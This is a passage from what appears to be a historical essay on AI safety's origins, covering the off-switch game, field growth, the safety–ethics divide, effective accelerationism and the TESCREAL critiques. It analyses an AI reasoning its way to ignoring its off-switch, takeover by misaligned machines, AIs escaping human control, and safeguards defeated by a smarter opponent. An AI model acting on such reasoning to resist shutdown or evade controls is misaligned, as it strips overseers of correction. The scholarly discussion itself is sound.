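The other two problems owe little to the institute. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky did retell an old story about a network that the army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks but that had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. But statisticians were already studying what happens when new data differ from the training data, and control engineers had long worried about machines that must learn without breaking anything.

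Resistance to correction became a speciality of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed making a robot unsure of what its owner wants. Suppose it is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the owner. If it acts at once, the average result is 2, and if it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits and leaves the switch working, the owner allows the good action and prevents the bad one, for an average of 5. In general, for an action of unknown value *u*,

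E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

so a robot that cares only about its owner's interests never loses by letting a perfectly reliable owner decide. But real owners make mistakes. If this one chooses wrongly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*q*, which falls below 2 once *q* exceeds three-eighths. A robot that has become certain of *u* gains nothing by waiting either, and any chance of a mistake then gives it a reason to ignore the switch.

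This resembles *Creating Friendly AI*, in which the machine treats its programmers' statements as imperfect evidence about its goal. But Russell had his own source for the method. In 1998, three years before Yudkowsky's text, he had proposed having programs infer people's goals from their behaviour. The institute may have helped draw his attention to the problem, since his textbook cited Yudkowsky by 2009.

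Machine learning researchers did not take up the institute's work on decision theory. Engineers who train a network on examples never write down a theory of rational choice, so they had no obvious place to use one. The institute wanted to know, for example, how a program should act when it faces an exact copy of itself and each can either cooperate or cheat. On the standard theory, each copy cheats, because its choice can't affect the other's. The institute's researchers thought a rational program should cooperate, because its copy will make the same choice. According to Open Philanthropy, when Karnofsky asked about current work in 2013, Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI and Christiano was developing "probabilistic metamathematics".

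Extrapolated volition gave way to a much simpler method, in which AI systems learn from people's choices. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Shane Legg and others showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. After about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip. Companies later trained chatbots in a similar way. The method captures what raters prefer given what they know now. Yudkowsky's more ambitious proposal was to work out what humanity would prefer if it knew more, but nobody knew how to do that.

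### Counting the field

In 2022 the field employed the equivalent of about 400 full-time people, 300 of them in technical research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total three years later at about 1,100, with technical research doubling to 600 and other work, such as governance and advocacy, growing fivefold to 500. The total grew by 40 per cent a year and would reach about 1,500 in 2026 if that rate continued.

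A reader replied that the estimate had left out dozens of organisations, and its author agreed to add those the reader had named. The definition of safety work affects the count even more. Roytburg and Miller found that 9,634 authors at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 wrote only on safety. Many were presumably students or people who wrote a single paper, and the search terms covered any research on making AI more reliable.

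Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that had appeared by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", which includes AI systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code, both old subjects of the institute. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer. Their search method favours that conclusion, because they used "robust" as a search term and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people continuing the institute's work publish. Still, someone who knew the field only from journals would be unlikely to guess that transhumanists had anything to do with it.

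### Safety and ethics

Organised research on AI ethics began at almost the same time. Belfield dates the start of a group working on fairness and accountability in machine learning to December 2014, a month before the Puerto Rico conference. The two communities have stayed largely separate since. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people from the same community. The figure would have been about half if specialists in each community had chosen partners from both at random. A few people connect the two communities, and 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between them.

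The split is less complete than these numbers suggest. 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used key terms from both fields, and any two specialisms would show some separation. But the split also reflects a real disagreement. Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, while some engineers find demands for justice too general to build into a system.

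Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should define itself as the attempt to reduce any harm from AI. They show that many researchers accept this definition when asked but in practice reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes. They object that this narrower usage affects whom governments consult and which harms get attention, and that research on catastrophic and other harms often uses the same methods. Adam Gleave, who runs a safety research organisation, made a similar point in an interview, saying that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of whether anyone can align it. A shared name would help with that kind of work, but it would help less with questions such as whether to halt superintelligence, on which the two groups want different things from governments.

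### How much of the old culture survived

At least 700 of the 1,100 jobs in the 2025 estimate did not exist three years earlier, so veterans of the 1990s lists can only be a tiny minority. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI safety has grown from "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists" into a respectable field.

Some of the newcomers were already familiar with transhumanism, though. The people Karnofsky met in 2007 gathered around Overcoming Bias, and he calls them "pre-effective-altruists" because it wasn't yet clear to him that altruism was their main interest. In 2009, Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, one of effective altruism's first organisations, in Oxford. He and Bostrom had published a defence of making people more intelligent in 2006. They proposed asking anyone who objects whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent. Someone who answers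 no must explain why the present level is the best one. This argument was among the closest in the effective altruists' early circle to what More had wanted from Self-Transformation.

Courses also assigned the older texts. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, wrote the reading list for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that effective altruists in Cambridge started in 2021. Its early versions included work by Bostrom, one of the Extropians, alongside recent machine learning papers, though a student could take the course without hearing of that group.

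Some people in the field think this influence lasted too long. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine complained that the field relied too much on the abstract arguments in Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Eight called the field too insular, and four thought people deferred too much to a few leaders. Jamie Bernardi said the old picture of an AI that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles doesn't fit language models, which get their ability from enormous amounts of human writing. He suggested that a language model that seeks power may have learned to do so from people.

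Evan Hubinger defended the older work, saying that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He now thinks the best research is all empirical. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, which matters because many of the interviewees criticised it. Even so, the most common answer to how AI might cause an existential catastrophe was still a takeover by a machine with the wrong goals. Seven people accepted that scenario to some degree, and two rejected it.

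## The same goals, opposite conclusions: AI safety and effective accelerationism

On 9 January 2026, Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI online, much as they had on the Extropians list in the late 1990s. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project hosted the debate, which had no moderator, and Ray Kurzweil opened it. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, described the speakers as "four longtime friends with different views". All four still want people to live longer and overcome the limits of the present human body, but Yudkowsky was the only one calling for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence.

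Max More granted that AI is risky, but according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he argued that anyone who counts the dangers of AI must also count the harm of doing without it, because everybody is dying of ageing and AGI might cure it. He thought that only a global authoritarian regime could keep everyone from building AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to freedom. This reasoning applies his proactionary principle to AI. He also asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, should all turn against people.

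Yudkowsky answered that variety would not help, because "something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would treat people just as a machine with a single objective would. This is a good answer about goals, but it does not address the possibility that rival AIs would hold one another in check, as More's friends in the free-market tradition would expect.

Max More also thought that language models were reaching their limits. METR later found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, which counts against his view.

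Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered the point about ageing directly. He told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences", and an answer follows from his prediction that AI would kill everyone, since nobody would be alive to benefit from a cure.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that prediction. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The assumption most favourable to More's argument is that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2027 and immediately end all death. If so, about 800 million people, or a tenth of humanity, would die during the thirteen-year delay, at the rate of 170,000 deaths a day given in Bostrom's 2026 timing paper. The delay would still save lives on balance if people used it to cut the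 chance of everyone dying by more than ten percentage points. If superintelligence cured only ageing, which causes about 100,000 of those daily deaths, a cut of six points would be enough. Yudkowsky thinks disaster almost certain, so he could expect a delay to reduce the risk by ten points, but someone who puts the whole risk at 5 per cent couldn't expect a reduction of even six.

Sandberg took a position between the two. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and thought that enough layers might be sufficient. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of the others, all four fail together one time in ten thousand. But an opponent more intelligent than the designers would look for a way through all four at once, so the failures would not be independent. Sandberg conceded that the layers would fail eventually. Vita-More wanted people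 to give some weight to the machines' preferences, and on her project's website she accuses Yudkowsky of treating speculation as prediction.

### Transhumanist hopes among people who fear AI

Yudkowsky hated death before he feared AI. In a 2007 essay he presented transhumanism as ordinary humanism without the exceptions. He argued that saving a life is right at any age, just as it is right to pull an unconscious six-year-old off a railway track or cure a sick man of 45. His younger brother had died in 2004, aged nineteen. In 2010 he wrote that parents who don't sign their children up for cryonics are lousy parents, and the hero of his Harry Potter story sets out to abolish death.

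Yudkowsky still hopes for something more than human. In January he said he had "some hope" for making people more intelligent, because many humans start out friendly and others can tell whether the change has worked. He was also open to whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which has long interested Sandberg. Extropians wanted to copy minds to live longer, but Yudkowsky would use the copies as safety researchers. He thought a hundred "extremely paranoid" copies could alter one of their number, watch what happened, and work up to superintelligence, or at least to solving the alignment problem.

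Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought that in that time it could prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150. Medicine might then keep ahead of ageing, he suggested, so that people could live as long as they wanted.

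Amodei argued that the doubling would be on trend, since life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. The comparison is generous because much of that gain came from saving infants and children. Living to 150 would instead require slowing ageing itself, which nobody has yet done in humans.

Max More could have endorsed most of Amodei's list in 1996, but Amodei rejected the transhumanists' style. He complained that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes good futures sound unreal, and he left uploading out even though he thought it almost certainly possible in principle. His hope may not have come from the transhumanists either. He trained as a biophysicist, and his father died in 2006 of an illness that became far more curable a few years later. Those experiences explain his hope at least as well as any influence from the Extropians.

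### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape on Twitter and the newsletter site Substack in 2022. Its followers want AI developed as fast as possible, and its name is a play on effective altruism. Its two main founders wrote under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. In December 2023, after comparing voice recordings, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

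In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said he saw pessimism about technology spreading in late 2021 and early 2022 and wanted to engineer "viral optimism" to counter it. He said he started the movement in a basement after leaving Google, selling his car, moving back in with his parents and spending about $100,000 on graphics chips.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) started from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which describes how matter behaves when an outside source keeps feeding it energy. On their reading, the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into waste heat. Living things spread because they do this well, and intelligence helps them find more energy. They saw companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism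 as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever makes civilisation grow. They argued that regulators can't steer capitalism because their models are too simple for such a complicated system. They concluded that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a grander version, in which Jezos told people building human-like AI that his side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Verdon told Fridman that part of the fun was that outsiders couldn't tell whether he was serious.

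### The physics

The LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* goes through England's theory in detail. It starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. If a process gives off entropy ΔS to its surroundings (measured in suitable units), then

chance of the reverse process / chance of the process = e<sup>−ΔS</sup>

Friction slows billiard balls by warming the cloth, and for the shot to run backwards, the cloth's atoms would all have to push the balls at the right moment. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to reverse. England used this to compare two possible outcomes for a system and found that the one that dissipates more energy is more likely, other things being equal.

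Other things are rarely equal. The odds of an outcome also depend on how close it is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could slip back from it, and how much the dissipation varies between the routes to it. Nobody can calculate these for a planet. Mercury gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth but has only 0.38 times the radius, so in total it receives between two-thirds and one and a half times as much. It turns that sunlight into heat without any life, just as a patch of bare soil does without a tree.

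England's derivation is probably sound, then, but Jezos and bayeslord drew far more from it than it can support. Their moral step, from what nature does to what people should do, is weaker still. A large share of infants died of natural causes until doctors intervened, and few people think the doctors were wrong to do so. And if physics made growth inevitable, it wouldn't need a movement to promote it.

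Verdon also proposed measuring progress by energy use, because he thought nobody could game that measure. By that measure, a superintelligence that killed everyone and covered the Earth with power stations would count as the greatest advance in history.

### Andreessen and Extropic

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped create the first popular web browser, reached a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and that slowing it down and letting people die "is a form of murder". He put "existential risk" first in a list of slogans that he said had demoralised society for sixty years, and called the precautionary principle deeply immoral. He wanted 50 billion people on Earth and then many more on other planets.

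Andreessen's accusation of murder is a harsher form of More's argument about ageing, and it has the same gap. He counted the deaths that AI might have prevented as a reason not to delay it, but didn't subtract the deaths that AI might have caused.

Verdon's contribution to faster AI is Extropic, a company that announced $14.1 million of early funding in December 2023. Its chips use the random electrical fluctuations in transistors, which ordinary chips suppress, to draw random samples from a probability distribution that the programmer sets. Many generative AI programs need such samples, and drawing them normally takes a lot of arithmetic. The company expects its chips to save a lot of energy. According to Extropic's *Summer 2026 Announcement* (2026), it had built dozens of desktop test systems and shipped them to early users.

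On 29 July Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million in funding. In 2023 Verdon had told Fridman that he trusted capitalism more than the state to put money to good use. His company now points out, correctly, that federal customers also bought the first integrated circuits. More's 1991 essay on spontaneous order contains no good answer to this point.

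### What came from the Extropians and what didn't

An Extropian of 1996 would have found much of this familiar. The Extropian principle of Boundless Expansion covered the settlement of space, and Spontaneous Order covered the case against planners. But neither similarity proves much about Extropian influence. Andreessen credits the argument about planners to the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom More also drew on. Verdon discusses space in terms of the Kardashev scale, a Soviet astronomer's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use. Andreessen's list of more than fifty "patron saints" includes Kurzweil, Jezos and bayeslord, but not More, Hanson or Moravec.

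The company's name, Extropic, is better evidence. More's magazine had made "extropy" the central term of a movement, and Verdon probably knew of it, at least secondhand. He doesn't say so in the Fridman interview, though, and a physicist who wanted the opposite of "entropic" could have coined the word independently. The name is an odd choice for him either way, since he praises life for producing entropy faster than a rock does.

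In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, "in contrast to transhumanism". That contrast would have puzzled people on the old Extropians list, where members planned to move their minds into computers and Moravec expected robots to supersede humanity. It suggests that e/acc's founders had not read much of the Extropians' work. Transhumanists were quicker to see the resemblance. A transhumanist newsletter endorsed the new movement in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), within days of Verdon's unmasking.

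The most distinctive ideas came from Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism as a process that builds machine intelligence and no longer needs people. Jezos and bayeslord credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and the phrase for their goal, a "technocapital singularity", comes from an essay he wrote in 1994. Verdon's favourite term, "hyperstition", meaning a belief that helps to make itself true, also came from Land's circle. Andreessen adopted Land's "techno-capital machine" but not his belief that nothing human would survive the process. Andreessen writes instead that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

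Effective accelerationism has at least three direct sources, and the Extropians may be only a distant influence. Only the name seems inherited, and even that is uncertain.

### The two arguments side by side

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, wrote in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that on a map of ideologies five feet wide, accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart. That fairly describes the futures they imagine, but their arguments diverge after the second premise. Yudkowsky would bomb a data centre to stop AI development, while Andreessen calls delaying it murder.

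| | The case for a halt (Yudkowsky) | The case for acceleration (Verdon and bayeslord) |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Superintelligence could bring long lives, abundance and the settlement of space | Agreed |
| Premise 2 | Delay therefore has a real cost | Agreed |
| Premise 3 | Anyone who builds it with present methods will almost certainly lose control of it | Competition between many AIs will keep any one of them from taking over |
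| Premise 4 | An AI that escapes control will probably make nothing worth having | More intelligent successors will be conscious and will carry civilisation further |
| Premise 5 | Governments can enforce a halt at a bearable price | A halt would hand AI to a few companies and the state |
| Conclusion | Stop now and build later, if at all | Build as fast as possible |

A little algebra shows how the third and fourth premises work together. Let a good future under human control be worth 1 and a future run by escaped machines be worth *w*. Let *p* be the chance of losing control if companies build superintelligence now, *q* the chance if they wait, and *c* the cost of waiting. Building now is worth 1 − *p*(1 − *w*) on average, and waiting is worth 1 − *q*(1 − *w*) − *c*. Waiting is therefore better if

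(*p* − *q*) × (1 − *w*) > *c*

A tenth of humanity might die before 2040, so *c* is 0.1 in these examples. If waiting cuts the risk from 95 to 50 per cent and escaped machines are worth nothing, the left side is 0.45 and waiting is clearly better. If the risk is only 2 per cent to begin with, the left side can't exceed 0.02, so waiting is worse. Waiting is also worse if *w* is 0.95, however large the risk, because the left side stays below 0.05. Yudkowsky therefore has to be right about both the risk and *w*, while an accelerationist has to be right about only one of them.

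Amodei doesn't fit either group. In 2025 he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. If all of that risk comes from losing control of AI, waiting would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below 15 per cent. He builds AI anyway, mainly because he doubts that everyone else would wait.

Verdon has two reasons for a low *p*. Having spent years using AI to engineer matter, he thinks experiments are too slow and costly for a machine to master nanotechnology overnight. He also asks people who predict doom to list every step required and give each a probability. If ten steps are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all of them happen is only 11 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, because people who do it forget that there are other routes to the same outcome and that later steps become more likely once the early ones have happened. The point about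 experiments is stronger, though it is more about how fast a machine could take over than whether it could.

More and Verdon would also put *c* far above 0.1, since they count tyranny among the harms. Verdon told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks was the power of AI "in the hands of the very few". Supporters of a halt can't dismiss this concern, because inspectors who could find every large cluster of chips would be powerful.

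### What would successors be worth?

Yudkowsky is not attached to biology either. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism, but said, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He disagrees with e/acc about whether good successors come about by themselves.

Jezos and bayeslord argue that intelligent machines without consciousness would lose out to conscious ones, but they give no reason to think that consciousness helps a machine win. Bostrom has long warned of the opposite case, a civilisation full of marvels with no conscious beings to enjoy them. Sandberg offered a better argument in January. He said that natural selection "totally lost control" of human beings, who now care about music and justice as well as offspring, so a machine's descendants might also come to value more than its original goal. Yudkowsky replied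 that nature is wonderful but "also pretty horrifying". Human evolution is also weak evidence that machines would turn out well, because it is a single case and the only people who can judge its outcome are its products.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) collected signs that people in Silicon Valley would welcome being replaced by AI. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, reported meeting many AI workers who thought it would be good to wipe out people. In June 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on a "worthy successor" to humanity. When an interviewer asked Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length before answering yes. Torres calls the wish for AI successors wildly popular in Silicon Valley, but Lanier's impression and a single symposium aren't enough to establish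 that.

### Do pause advocates still want superintelligence?

Torres made the same criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres accuses them of wanting superintelligence as quickly as possible, hiding this from the readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and hoping for a future that would itself end the human species.

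MIRI does want smarter-than-human AI eventually. In a 2024 report, it wrote that never building such systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential", and that humanity should build them only once it knows how to do so safely. "As quickly as possible" is a strange description of this position, because Yudkowsky has said the safety work could take thirty years or more, and he and Soares want a ban with no end date.

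This is not much of a secret either. MIRI published the statement, though in a footnote, and Yudkowsky has said more startling things in recorded interviews. But in the book, he and his co-author write that humanity "could still decide not to build it", and a reader could easily think they oppose ever building superintelligence. People asked to support a ban should know that its leading advocates hope to see it lifted.

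Torres can cite Yudkowsky's own words about the human species. Yudkowsky told Faggella that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create godlike beings who still cared about each other. He added that this isn't the choice people face. In another conversation, he imagined clearing the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park. Yudkowsky evidently includes posthuman descendants in the humanity he hopes will survive, unlike most people who sign petitions against extinction.

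Torres goes too far in concluding that controlled and uncontrolled superintelligence lead to the same outcome because *Homo sapiens* disappears either way. The difference would matter a great deal to people now alive. An uncontrolled superintelligence would kill them all, while under a controlled one, Yudkowsky sees a case for letting them choose eternal youth and refuse any change to their brains. This objection to Torres is weaker for their descendants, since Yudkowsky also questioned whether having ordinary human children would be ethical once transhuman ones were possible.

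The charge fits MIRI much better than it fits the wider campaign. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, has attacked transhumanism for years. The protest group Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and so does Torres.

### Safety researchers who reject the transhumanist future

Some researchers don't want the transhumanist future even if it can be made safe. Musk has suggested that people could keep up with AI by linking their brains to it. Stuart Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that if humans need brain surgery to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for powerful tools that people control and against superintelligence.

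The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Torres quotes with approval, denies that superintelligence will ever be safe to build. He compares a guarantee that a self-rewriting system will stay safe through every new version to a perpetual motion machine. If he is right, the second step of MIRI's plan to stop now and build later can never be taken safely.

Others object to a peaceful handover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues described how people could lose their influence without any machine rebelling. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour, and companies need workers and customers. Once AI does the work, governments and companies have less reason to respond to people, and they may drift away from what people want while they continue to grow. Verdon would consider such a civilisation healthy because he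 would judge it by its energy use.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from nearly the same premise as Beff Jezos. In a 2023 paper he argued that competition between companies and between armies will favour AIs that gather resources and escape human control, and he concluded that people should restrain that competition.

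## How historians, critics and insiders judge the inheritance

Hendrycks and Beff Jezos both expect competition to favour AIs that gather resources, but they draw opposite conclusions. Some critics think such disagreements matter less than the beliefs behind them. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they treat as one bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is Ben Goertzel's programme of merging with machines, spreading through space and eventually engineering spacetime. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argued that this bundle drives the race to build AGI and is rooted in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock.

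### Gebru and Torres on a single ideology

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres based *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the writings of people who led the push for AGI, investigative reporting on funding, and the work of historians of eugenics. They found that the seven TESCREAL movements share roots and members, a belief in both paradise and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and influence in the technology industry.

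The acronym began as a way to shorten sentences. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with Gebru, Torres gave the example of Bostrom, who had joined the Extropians, expected a singularity, knew Goertzel well, ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and helped to found longtermism. Explaining such details for each person made the paper unmanageable. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres added a historical reason for grouping the movements together. Each grew out of earlier ones and the same people shaped several of them, so they resemble towns that have spread until nobody can find the borders.

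The argument about eugenics concerns two waves. Eugenicists in the first wave tried to control who had children, while those in the second, which followed the arrival of genetic engineering, hoped to change people directly, within a single generation. Julian Huxley connects the two, since he proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Many philosophers call the newer version "liberal eugenics" because parents, not the state, would choose, but Torres doubts it would stay liberal in practice.

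Huxley is weak evidence about the Extropians, who could have taken a word from him without taking his views on breeding. The more recent evidence is better. Globaia, in a digest of the 2024 article, describes a scoring system the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people, in which candidates lost points for an IQ of 100. Bostrom, in his 2002 paper on existential risk, lists the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, but adds that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution works too slowly to matter before other technologies overtake it. The score and the paper show that people in these circles thought about human worth and intelligence in ways that should make others uneasy, but not that anyone wanted AGI for that reason.

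Torres has also changed the definition of a "TESCREAList". In 2023 the term meant anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, so two people could both qualify without sharing an ideology. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) applies it to anyone who accepts the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. This is simpler, but it makes the claim that TESCREAL is the ideology of Silicon Valley true by definition.

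### Brennan's reply

The blogger Ozy Brennan answered in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual premises. Both think that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. A name for the shared premises helps outsiders follow the argument.

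Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and Oliver Habryka has said that he has never met a cosmist. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to kill everyone within thirty years, not on what they believe about future generations.

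Much of Brennan's essay then attacks Torres's wish to slow or halt technological innovation. Doing so may be a bad idea, but that has no bearing on whether Torres has the history right.

Brennan has the stronger argument on the main point. The bundle describes fairly well who knew whom and what they took for granted, but it predicts very little as an ideology, since its members include both Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Torres would answer that both want the same utopia. But Anthony Aguirre argues against building superintelligence, and he helped found the Future of Life Institute, which Torres lists among the bundle's leading organisations.

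Gebru and Torres also make a serious argument that doesn't depend on any history, including Huxley's connection to eugenics. Engineers can test a system built for one purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety, according to the abstract of their 2024 article, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a stated scope instead.

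### Torres's articles of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put AI safety in the news. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, responded that the field's aims, as its founders conceived them, are broadly "pro-extinctionist". The argument runs as follows:

1. An existential catastrophe is anything that prevents a cosmic, posthuman utopia.
2. Alignment means making sure that a superintelligence causes no existential catastrophe.
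3. Alignment therefore means that the superintelligence brings the utopia about.

The third step doesn't follow, because a superintelligence could avoid ruining the future without deciding what people do with it. The first step is also narrower than Bostrom's 2003 wording, which referred to permanently and drastically curtailing the potential of intelligent life. Torres's argument is stronger for Yudkowsky, who hoped for a transhumanist future and expected a Friendly AI to deliver it, but most people now working in the field never adopted those views.

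*The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, a November article by Torres (2026), has better evidence, quoted from a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei. According to the profile, one night in 2007 Amodei, who had just read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, talked about it at length to a visiting friend and told him that AI could surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. By Torres's account, the profile also covers Amodei's involvement in effective altruism and rationalism, and describes how the work of both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shaped his outlook. His training in biology and his father's death could still explain his hopes about medicine, but a transhumanist influence on him now looks considerably more likely. Torres presents the profile as a sign that the press is starting to accept the whole theory, but one man's history is limited support for such a broad conclusion.

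Torres belonged to this world from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), and worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's next book about the singularity. *Humor and Dread* (Torres, 2026) announces talks with about fifteen academics and activists to found an "anti-TESCREAL institute". Few critics have read as much of the material or have as large a stake in how it is judged.

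### Gleiberman on safety as inoculation

Gleiberman makes a more specific charge than Gebru and Torres, who describe a worldview. She accuses effective altruism's leaders of using a tactic, and calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". On her account, they won trust with bed nets and deworming pills, then led recruits from helping the distant poor to helping future people, and finally to the transhumanists' old agenda of superintelligence and space.

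She compares what transhumanists and effective altruists published, and looks at where the money went. Her central idea is inoculation, which she takes from the communication scholar Vincent Mosco and the critic Roland Barthes. Just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can resist the real one, people can protect a project by admitting its faults before anyone else does. Transhumanists who warn that AI might kill everybody can no longer be dismissed as naive optimists, and they become the obvious people to make it safe. If they also call the technology inevitable, the public stops asking whether to build it and asks only who should build it.

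The continuity she finds is real. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?", years before effective altruism had a name. In 2018 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. The grants she cites also suggest continuity. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, nearly $3 million to a laboratory that maps brains, and $8.3 million for research on ageing. It also supported Pieter Abbeel's work as AI safety, and he later co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers. But she picked these grants as examples, and without a count of all the grants, we can't tell how typical they are.

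Gleiberman's account treats a researcher's praise of AI as promotion and his warnings as inoculation. Because it explains both equally well, neither supports it. But the account does make one prediction that could prove it wrong. A vaccine has to be weak, so people who are inoculating a project should never ask for anything that would badly damage it. Gleiberman commits herself to this when she writes that effective altruists think it wrong-headed to halt or ban superintelligence.

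MIRI fails that test. Its leaders campaign for a worldwide halt with no end date, which someone trying to promote AI would be unlikely to choose. MIRI does still want superintelligence one day, as Gleiberman could reply, but that would make her thesis a claim about distant hopes, and she offered it as an explanation of present policy. The AI companies fit her account much better. OpenAI and Anthropic warn about the technology, describe it as coming anyway, and raise money to build it.

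Karnofsky's history counts against the Trojan horse theory that charity for the poor was a planned stepping stone. As a co-founder of GiveWell, he was one of the main builders of that charity work, yet he first heard the transhumanists' case in 2007 and didn't explain why he had come to accept it until 2016. Others seem to have persuaded him gradually, in a social circle where they had many chances to do so.

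### Taillandier's three futures

Gleiberman thanks the historian Apolline Taillandier for comments on a draft, but Taillandier's work suggests more than one lineage. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), whose title borrows from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, she studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She placed it in the context of liberal political thought after the Second World War and found three posthuman futures, each with a different idea of who or what makes history. The examples in the last column come from the Extropians' circle, and she might sort some of them differently.

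| Type of future | What brings it about | Example |
|---|---|---|
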